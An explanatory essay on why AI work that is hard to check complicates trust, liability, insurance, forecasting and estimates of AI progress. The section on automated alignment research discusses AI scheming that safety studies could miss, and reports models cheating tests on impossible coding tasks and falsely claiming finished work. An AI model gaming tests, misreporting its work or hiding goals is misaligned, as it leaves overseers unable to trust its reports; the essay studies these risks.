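Utah had already let an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a good record with blood pressure tablets doesn't count towards antidepressants. Physicians then review a random sample of about 10 percent of later renewals. Even 250 clean reviews only rule out error rates above 1.2 percent, and some of these drugs can do much more harm than others. Winship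 Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes particular concern about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April.

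Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described the renewal pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license". A doctor's licence covers a huge range of work based on a limited set of exams and supervised practice. This is reasonable because people who are good at some tasks tend to be good at others, and because doctors usually know when something is beyond their ability and have careers to lose. AI abilities are more uneven. GPT-4 helped Boston Consulting Group's consultants develop a shoe but led many of them to choose the wrong clothing brand, although both tasks looked like ordinary consulting work.

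Utah's permission is therefore much narrower than a doctor's licence. Nolla can't use it for any service outside its approved proposal, and changing the proposal requires a signed amendment. The permission may also be less secure than it looks. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and that the AI might count as a medical device needing federal review.

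### A track record for forecasts

Even among people, credentials are a poor guide to some kinds of judgment. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and many of the experts did little better than chance.

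Anyone can score a forecast without knowing how the forecaster reached it, so this method applies to AI as easily as to people. It works fastest when many questions resolve soon. The forecasting site Metaculus (2026) runs a contest with new questions every week from late August to the start of January. A forecaster there can build in months the kind of record that would take 19 years for an adviser who makes ten predictions a year and is right 60 percent of the time.

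Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
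| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Which AI a client uses also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08.

The table also shows how quickly a track record goes out of date. A client who relied on the results from mid-2025 would have badly underrated the systems available a year later. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now considers them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The systems improved in this case, but a new version could also be worse at something its predecessor did well.

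These results are a good reason to take the best AI systems seriously on questions about public events in the next few months, but a much weaker reason to trust their advice on a one-off decision. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to other kinds. For example, a conditional forecast might ask how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

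Strategy depends heavily on conditional forecasts. The client with the market brief wants to know what the company will earn if it enters, and nobody can score that forecast if the company stays out. When a condition comes true only one time in five, building a track record takes five times as many forecasts as it would if the condition always came true. The scored cases aren't a fair sample either, because companies mostly enter markets that look promising.

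A client can get some evidence of an AI's reliability by asking it to predict smaller, nearer events, such as whether the main competitor will cut its prices by March or whether half of the first 200 customers will order again within six months. If the AI does well on several dozen questions like these, the client has a reason to trust its view of this market over the coming year. Its five-year forecast would still be largely untested, and a good score wouldn't show whether the AI had missed a better option.

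### Who pays for an error nobody has found

People also trust experts because they can sue them, which compensates clients and gives experts a reason to be careful. With AI, the threat of a lawsuit has to motivate the companies that build and use it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

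Utah addressed liability before the first prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Patients who are physically harmed keep their remedies under any law the agreement doesn't waive. According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic has acknowledged that the company and its physicians are liable in the renewal pilot, and one of its physicians remains the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone.

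But a liable company pays only for errors that somebody discovers. Until then, the person harmed bears the loss and may not know about it. A patient whose cream is too weak may blame their skin, and a company that enters the wrong market on bad advice may blame a recession. Even if that company later finds the mistake, it has to show that the mistake caused its loss. Businesses can therefore profit from unchecked AI work while others bear much of the harm, a danger the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu have also raised.

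Insurance could spread the losses. In 2025 the company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for claims by people harmed when an AI tool performs worse than its owner expected from an initial assessment. Since January 2026, however, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for them. Armilla's approach needs a reliable initial assessment, which is much easier to make for a chatbot that answers questions about fares than for one that recommends strategies.

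Insurers set prices by estimating the number and size of future claims. Errors that surface late make the first estimates too low. Suppose a company uses AI for 1,000 analyses over a year, 1 percent contain a serious error, and each error costs $50,000. The year's errors will eventually cost $500,000. If they take 18 months to surface on average, only about 27 percent will have surfaced by the end of the year, and the insurer will know of about $135,000 in losses.

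Shared mistakes are probably a bigger difficulty. An insurer might cover 1,000 law firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the firms use the same model, and the risk comes from a single flaw with a 1 percent chance of appearing, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but in one year in a hundred the insurer will face 1,000 claims and owe $100 million.

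Insurers cover human consultants, even though clients can't check most of their advice either. They can do this because they base premiums on claims rather than errors, and they could do the same for AI advice once they have data on enough claims. A low premium would then be weak evidence that the advice is good, because clients might seldom discover the mistakes or be unable to prove them.

### Decisions that can be undone

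A client who can't tell whether advice is right can still limit the damage if it's wrong, which lowers c in Lijo's formula. If the people who use a brief could undo an error in 60 minutes instead of 600, the threshold for checking would rise from 0.85 percent to 10 percent, and the company would need 29 clean audits instead of 352. Software companies often do this by releasing a new version to a small share of users and going back to the old one if something breaks.

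The market entry decision can be made safer in a similar way. Entry costs $4 million and earns $10 million if demand is strong, which the AI considers 60 percent likely. Suppose the company can first spend $400,000 on a trial in one city that shows whether demand is strong, and enter only if it is. The expected profit is

0.6 × ($10 million − $4 million) − $0.4 million = $3.2 million

compared with $2 million from entering at once. The trial also protects the company if the AI is wrong. If the true chance of strong demand is only 30 percent, entering at once loses an average of $1 million, while starting with the trial still makes $1.4 million. Starting with the trial is the best choice for any chance between about 7 and 90 percent, so the company hardly needs to know whether the AI's estimate was right.

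Few trials are this informative. The trial city may not be typical, and a competitor may use the delay to enter first. The company also has to discover a mistake while it can still change course. If errors take an average of 18 months to discover, a 30-day right to cancel a contract will help with only about 5 percent of them.

Some decisions cannot be undone, such as having an operation or giving strangers access to medical records. For these, it may be worth paying someone to redo the AI's work, even if checking it costs as much as doing it from scratch.

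## What hard-to-check work means for AI progress and forecasts

A company that pays someone to redo an AI's work to check it saves no labour, however good the AI is. When AI transforms the economy therefore depends partly on how much checking people still have to do. The usual AI milestones differ greatly in how they account for checking.

### Milestones that allow for human checking

METR lists several definitions of advanced AI that depend on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 percent a year. An AI that makes frequent mistakes could meet either definition if people caught enough of them. It might meet the profit target even if they didn't, because customers can pay for a report long before they discover its mistakes.

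In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, Tom Davidson used a stricter milestone, the share of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily automate". Tasks count only if AI can do them and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does them. If a person still spends hours checking each draft, the task arguably doesn't count.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ties its "automated coder" milestone to an 80 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes successfully 80 percent of the time. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, one of the group's forecasters cut his estimate of the horizon needed for the milestone from three years to one year. An AI at that level would still fail one in five projects that would take a person a year. That may be acceptable for code if tests show which projects failed.

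Suppose an AI succeeds on a share p of tasks. A person checks every result, catches every failure and does the failed tasks by hand. If r is the check-to-work ratio, then

human time, as a share of the time without AI = r + (1 − p)

The AI saves time only if p is greater than r, meaning that its success rate has to exceed the check-to-work ratio.

| Check-to-work ratio | Speedup if AI is right 50% of the time | Right 80% | Right 99% |
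|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8× | 4× | 17× |
| 0.27 (the GDPval average) | 1.3× | 2.1× | 3.6× |
| 0.5 | None | 1.4× | 2× |
| 1 | 0.67× | 0.83× | 0.99× |

An AI that often fails can still be very useful if its output is quick to check. But when checking takes as long as doing the work, even an AI that is right 99 percent of the time leaves its user slightly slower. A company can then save time only by skipping the check, either after running enough audits to show that the AI is reliable or without knowing how often it is wrong. So a forecast that AI will soon succeed at 80 percent of strategy work does not imply that companies will save much time on strategy.

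### Training on work that a program can score

AI may also improve more slowly at hard-to-check work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Jason Wei's "verifier's law" is based on this process. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

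- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- it is possible to check many solutions at once
- the score closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the score can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them

If testing a piece of code takes one second, a single computer can score a million attempts in under 12 days. The specialists who checked research reports for *DeepFact* needed about 25 minutes per claim, so a million judgments would take one person more than 200 years of full-time work.

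Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best ones. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. The method doesn't need to work on other problems, because people wanted the solution to this one.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to check. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore includes too few hard-to-check tasks to show how much worse AI does on them.

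Even when answers are easy to check, a model can learn from the scores only if some of its guesses score better than others. A computer can confirm the factors of a 600-digit number almost instantly by multiplying them, but if all of a model's guesses are wrong, they get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

Work that is hard for a customer to check can still be easy to score in training. A customer can't check a forecast of next year's sales, but a developer can train a model on thousands of older questions whose answers are known, as long as the model hasn't already seen those answers. This may be one reason AI systems have nearly caught up with professional forecasters on short-term questions.

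### Greenblatt's estimate of the gap

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared METR's mix of test tasks with software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he estimated that the 50 percent time horizon was around 20 times longer on the easy-to-check tasks, and he thought a gap of well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a gap of about 4 times.

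With a 20-fold gap, an AI that completes half of the day-long tasks in METR's mix would complete half of the easy-to-check tasks that take a month of working days. Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write tests and then keep improving its program until it passes them. A bad decision leads to a failed test, so the AI can correct it and continue.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and the AI then did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was low quality, and at least one of the programs had bugs and missing features. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, the AI made a few days' to a little over a week's progress.

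These are one person's judgments about projects he chose not to identify, so the factor of 20 is a rough estimate. It also applies only to a 50 percent success rate. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 the 50 percent horizon on such tasks would be years to decades, but the 90 percent horizon would be more like hours or days. An AI could therefore complete half of its year-long projects and still fail more than one in ten of those that take a week. He adds that an AI with a 50 percent success rate fails mostly because some tasks are too hard for it, not at random. Having it retry a failed task may help less than the success rate suggests.

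Greenblatt divides tasks into three levels. The examples here are illustrative.

| Who can check the work cheaply | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI, while it works | Rewriting a program to run faster with the same results |
| The developer during training, but not the AI while it works | Forecasting sales for a year that has already ended |
| Neither | Deciding whether a company should enter a market |

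He thinks performance drops most when the AI can't check its own work, and that the further drop when developers can't check it in training either is much smaller. If he is right, the verifier's law explains only part of the advantage of easy-to-check tasks, and a company could gain a lot by giving an AI tests or reference data to use during a task.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers another explanation. Very large software tasks are often easy to split among many workers who each know little about the whole, which suits AI agents whether or not the work is easy to check. Both explanations could be true, and Greenblatt's projects don't give us a way to distinguish them.

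Greenblatt also thinks AI's taste and judgment are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. By taste and judgment, he means making good decisions when the right choice isn't obvious. In his view, judgment doesn't transfer well between fields and comes mostly from practice in the same field or from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He guesses pretraining is improving two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

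Hard-to-check work affects how quickly AI can speed up its own development. Much AI research requires expensive experiments, or judgment about which experiments to run and what the results mean. Greenblatt therefore expects that AI that excels only at easy-to-check tasks would speed up research moderately, until something else limited progress. Even so, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent, because he was impressed by how fast AI had progressed on easy-to-check work and expected a large increase in computing power.

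His median date for a milestone called parity in AI research is early 2031. At parity, a leading AI company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. People might still be checking a lot of the output at that point.

### Progress that a pass mark hides

Greenblatt's view of judgment comes largely from working with the models. Someone who uses AI every day mostly notices whether an idea is good enough to use, and so can miss progress. The researcher who scored twelve models against 14 requirements for reproducing a published experiment found a clear example of this in August 2026.

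The models had to program a simple debate about a handwritten digit. One player argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels. After six pixels, a judge decides who is right. Complete successes became common only with GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising for years, since GPT-3.5.

Steady progress can look sudden when a model must meet every requirement to succeed. If it has the same independent chance of meeting each of 14 requirements, its chance of meeting all of them is that chance raised to the 14th power.

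| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

A user who saw only the outputs that met every requirement would notice almost no change as the model's success rate on each requirement rose from 50 to 70 percent, but a dramatic change as it rose from 90 to 99 percent.

This is a good reason not to assume that AI has stopped improving at research just because its papers still get rejected. But it's weak evidence that AI is about to succeed. The experiment covered one task, which already had a correct solution, and the researcher knew the 14 requirements. With a new research question, experts may not agree on the requirements until someone has answered it. One requirement could also be much harder than the rest, so models could meet only 13 of the 14 for years.

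### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI progress extends to work that people have to judge. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

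| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), said AI agents performed "near the floor". The figures for Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the jump with Fable 5 to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher rate of 16.1 percent.

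Part of the increase up to July came from better testing conditions rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added an AI critic that reviewed each draft and sent it back for changes. Customers can use those tools too, so the gains are still real.

A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly on work that a program can't score. It is weaker evidence about work that people struggle to judge, because a customer can see many of the faults in a ring design or an advertisement. The judges also had the professional's version for comparison, which a customer who hires an AI instead of a professional would not have.

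Even on these projects, a quick look can be misleading. One project required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen, which a judge could see only by opening it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent to match the human judges' overall pass rate of about 3 percent on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The agent passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. The agent ranked the models well, but its pass rates for these two were more than double the human rates. A forecaster who relied on its scores would have thought AI was much closer to replacing freelancers than it was.

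The index also gives a reason not to apply forecasts for software to other work. Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. But on the freelance projects, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The models could not yet transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took minutes to make some digital art that takes people hours. A longer time horizon for code is therefore weak evidence about when AI will be able to do a particular freelance job.

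Matching professionals on a test doesn't guarantee that AI will have a large economic effect. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained small. The effort of checking AI output could explain part of the difference, but companies also need time to adopt new tools, and GDPval leaves out much of what a job involves.

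### When checking limits growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what the economy gains from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Their model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it doesn't fall with them, because it depends on people's time and experience. The model sets it at

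cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth is known / expert's experience

Waiting to find out whether work is correct is a burden on the person who approved it, because they remain responsible for any error until it appears. A programming error might appear within milliseconds, but it can take years to learn that an investment was bad.

A company automates a task if AI costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a fixed budget. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones, shown here with illustrative examples.

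| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: code with good tests | Runaway Risk Zone: a ten-year business plan |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing a company's next leader |

Suppose AI can cheaply do 40 percent of all tasks, and people can afford to check half of those. The 20 percent they can afford to check are in the Safe Industrial Zone, and the other 20 percent are in the Runaway Risk Zone. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks AI can cheaply do. If people can still afford to check half of them, each zone doubles to 40 percent of all tasks, so the economy gets twice as much reliable AI work and twice as much that nobody can afford to check.

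Companies may still use unchecked work because they keep the savings but bear only part of the losses. For example, a firm might save $400 by skipping a check on a report that has a 5 percent chance of causing a $20,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so the check is worth paying for if it would catch most errors. But if customers bear three quarters of the loss, the firm's expected share is only $250, so it makes more money by skipping the check.

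Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks, and AI is taking those over. In their model, if people spend half as much time on routine work and no other practice replaces it, the long-run stock of experience halves and, if wages stay the same, the cost of checking doubles.

Whether checking becomes the main limit depends heavily on the model's assumptions, most importantly that checking takes human time. If software learns to do a check, as when Lean confirms a mathematical proof, the model counts that check as ordinary production. The checking category then includes only the checks that machines can't do, so it's unsurprising that human time limits it. The model doesn't show how large that category will be in ten years.

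Catalini and colleagues also take wages, the budget for checking and the growth of computing power as given. They assume that AI checkers make the problem worse by sharing the blind spots of the AI they check, but they don't estimate the size of this effect from data. Different AI systems make some of the same mistakes, but the AI checkers in *DeepFact* helped specialists find many errors that the specialists had missed.

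MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, describes human checking time as "fixed by biology". In the model itself, however, better tools and simulated practice can lower the cost of checking.

Some evidence does fit the model. MIT Sloan notes that people have so far adopted AI mainly where they can check its output quickly, such as for summaries, images and code. But checking a summary's accuracy means reading the original, so only its readability is quick to check. People may instead have adopted AI where it was useful and mistakes did little harm.

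*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. The model treats a project as a series of decisions, some of which the AI can't predict from what it already knows. A person has to make those decisions and inspect the rest of the output. Doubling the size of a project therefore doubles the human effort, even with a much better AI, which only reduces the effort per decision. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, which may not hold if there are automatic tests, formal proofs or an AI that learns during the project.

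Auditing a sample of the outputs may also reduce the amount of checking. A company that tolerates a fixed error rate can audit a few hundred outputs whether it produces a thousand or a million. This doesn't work as well when one mistake can ruin the project. If such a project has 1,000 decisions, the AI can get only about one decision in 20,000 wrong to keep the chance of failure at 5 percent. Confirming that error rate takes about 60,000 audits with no mistakes found, and a project twice as large would need twice as many.

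The same limit applies to whole jobs. If AI makes 60 percent of a person's work ten times faster and the other 40 percent is too hard to check for AI to save any time, the person works about 2.2 times as fast overall. Even if AI did the 60 percent instantly, the overall speedup would be only 2.5 times. A forecast that applies the speedup from coding to the whole economy could therefore be far too high. A forecast that treats this limit as fixed would be too low if people found faster ways to check the work or discovered that they could trust AI with the remaining 40 percent.

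### Safety research that looks right

Hard-to-check work could be most dangerous in AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many AI developers hope to use today's AI to make its successors safe. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

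In one imagined scenario, each generation of AI helps estimate whether the next one is scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). People can't test this directly by giving a powerful new system the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well that evidence applies to the new system.

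The overall assessment could be wrong even if each study is sound. Suppose there is an even chance that a system is scheming. Ten studies each have a 70 percent chance of detecting scheming if it is present, and a system that isn't scheming always passes. If the studies are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.0006 percent. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption and would miss any scheming, the same results leave about a 9 percent chance that the system is scheming.

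Human researchers share assumptions too, but the institute's researchers give several reasons to expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the system being tested. It can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush, and later it may use arguments that no person can follow.

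In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. If a safety assessment of a powerful AI is mistaken, the event that exposes the mistake could be the disaster the assessment was supposed to prevent.

The argument shows how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is. The paper cites evidence that current models misreport their work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. The researchers say that many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch. They worry about harder tasks, where nobody has a reliable count of errors.

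### Whether skill transfers

Some people expect AI trained on enough checkable tasks to also become good at tasks that are hard to check. The institute's researchers cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this view. A model that learns to find mistakes in code and mathematics may become more careful in other work, as a person might. If so, a shortage of checkable training tasks in strategy or alignment wouldn't hold AI back for long.

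One piece of evidence for this view is that models have become good at writing, even though no program can reliably score an essay. The institute's researchers reply that people can judge most writing well enough to train a model on their ratings. A better test would be a task on which human judgment is consistently wrong.

The same reply applies to much of the Remote Labor Index. The models may have improved at design and animation because skills transferred from code, or because developers trained them on similar work with human or AI graders. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Greenblatt has also found that judgment transfers poorly between fields, which counts against the strongest form of the view, though this is one researcher's impression and the models have changed since April.

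Developers could also train AI on an easier task that resembles the hard one. For example, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests in order to teach it to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the AI will learn to predict the results of flawed tests.

Researchers can measure transfer on some hard-to-check tasks. The institute's researchers suggest using questions that experts can grade but other people can't. Developers could train a model using only the non-experts' ratings, then have experts grade its answers. The researchers also suggest research questions settled after the model's training data ends. If models trained on checkable work kept doing better on such questions, forecasters would have good evidence of transfer, but they would still have to guess how well it extends to questions that nobody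 has settled yet.
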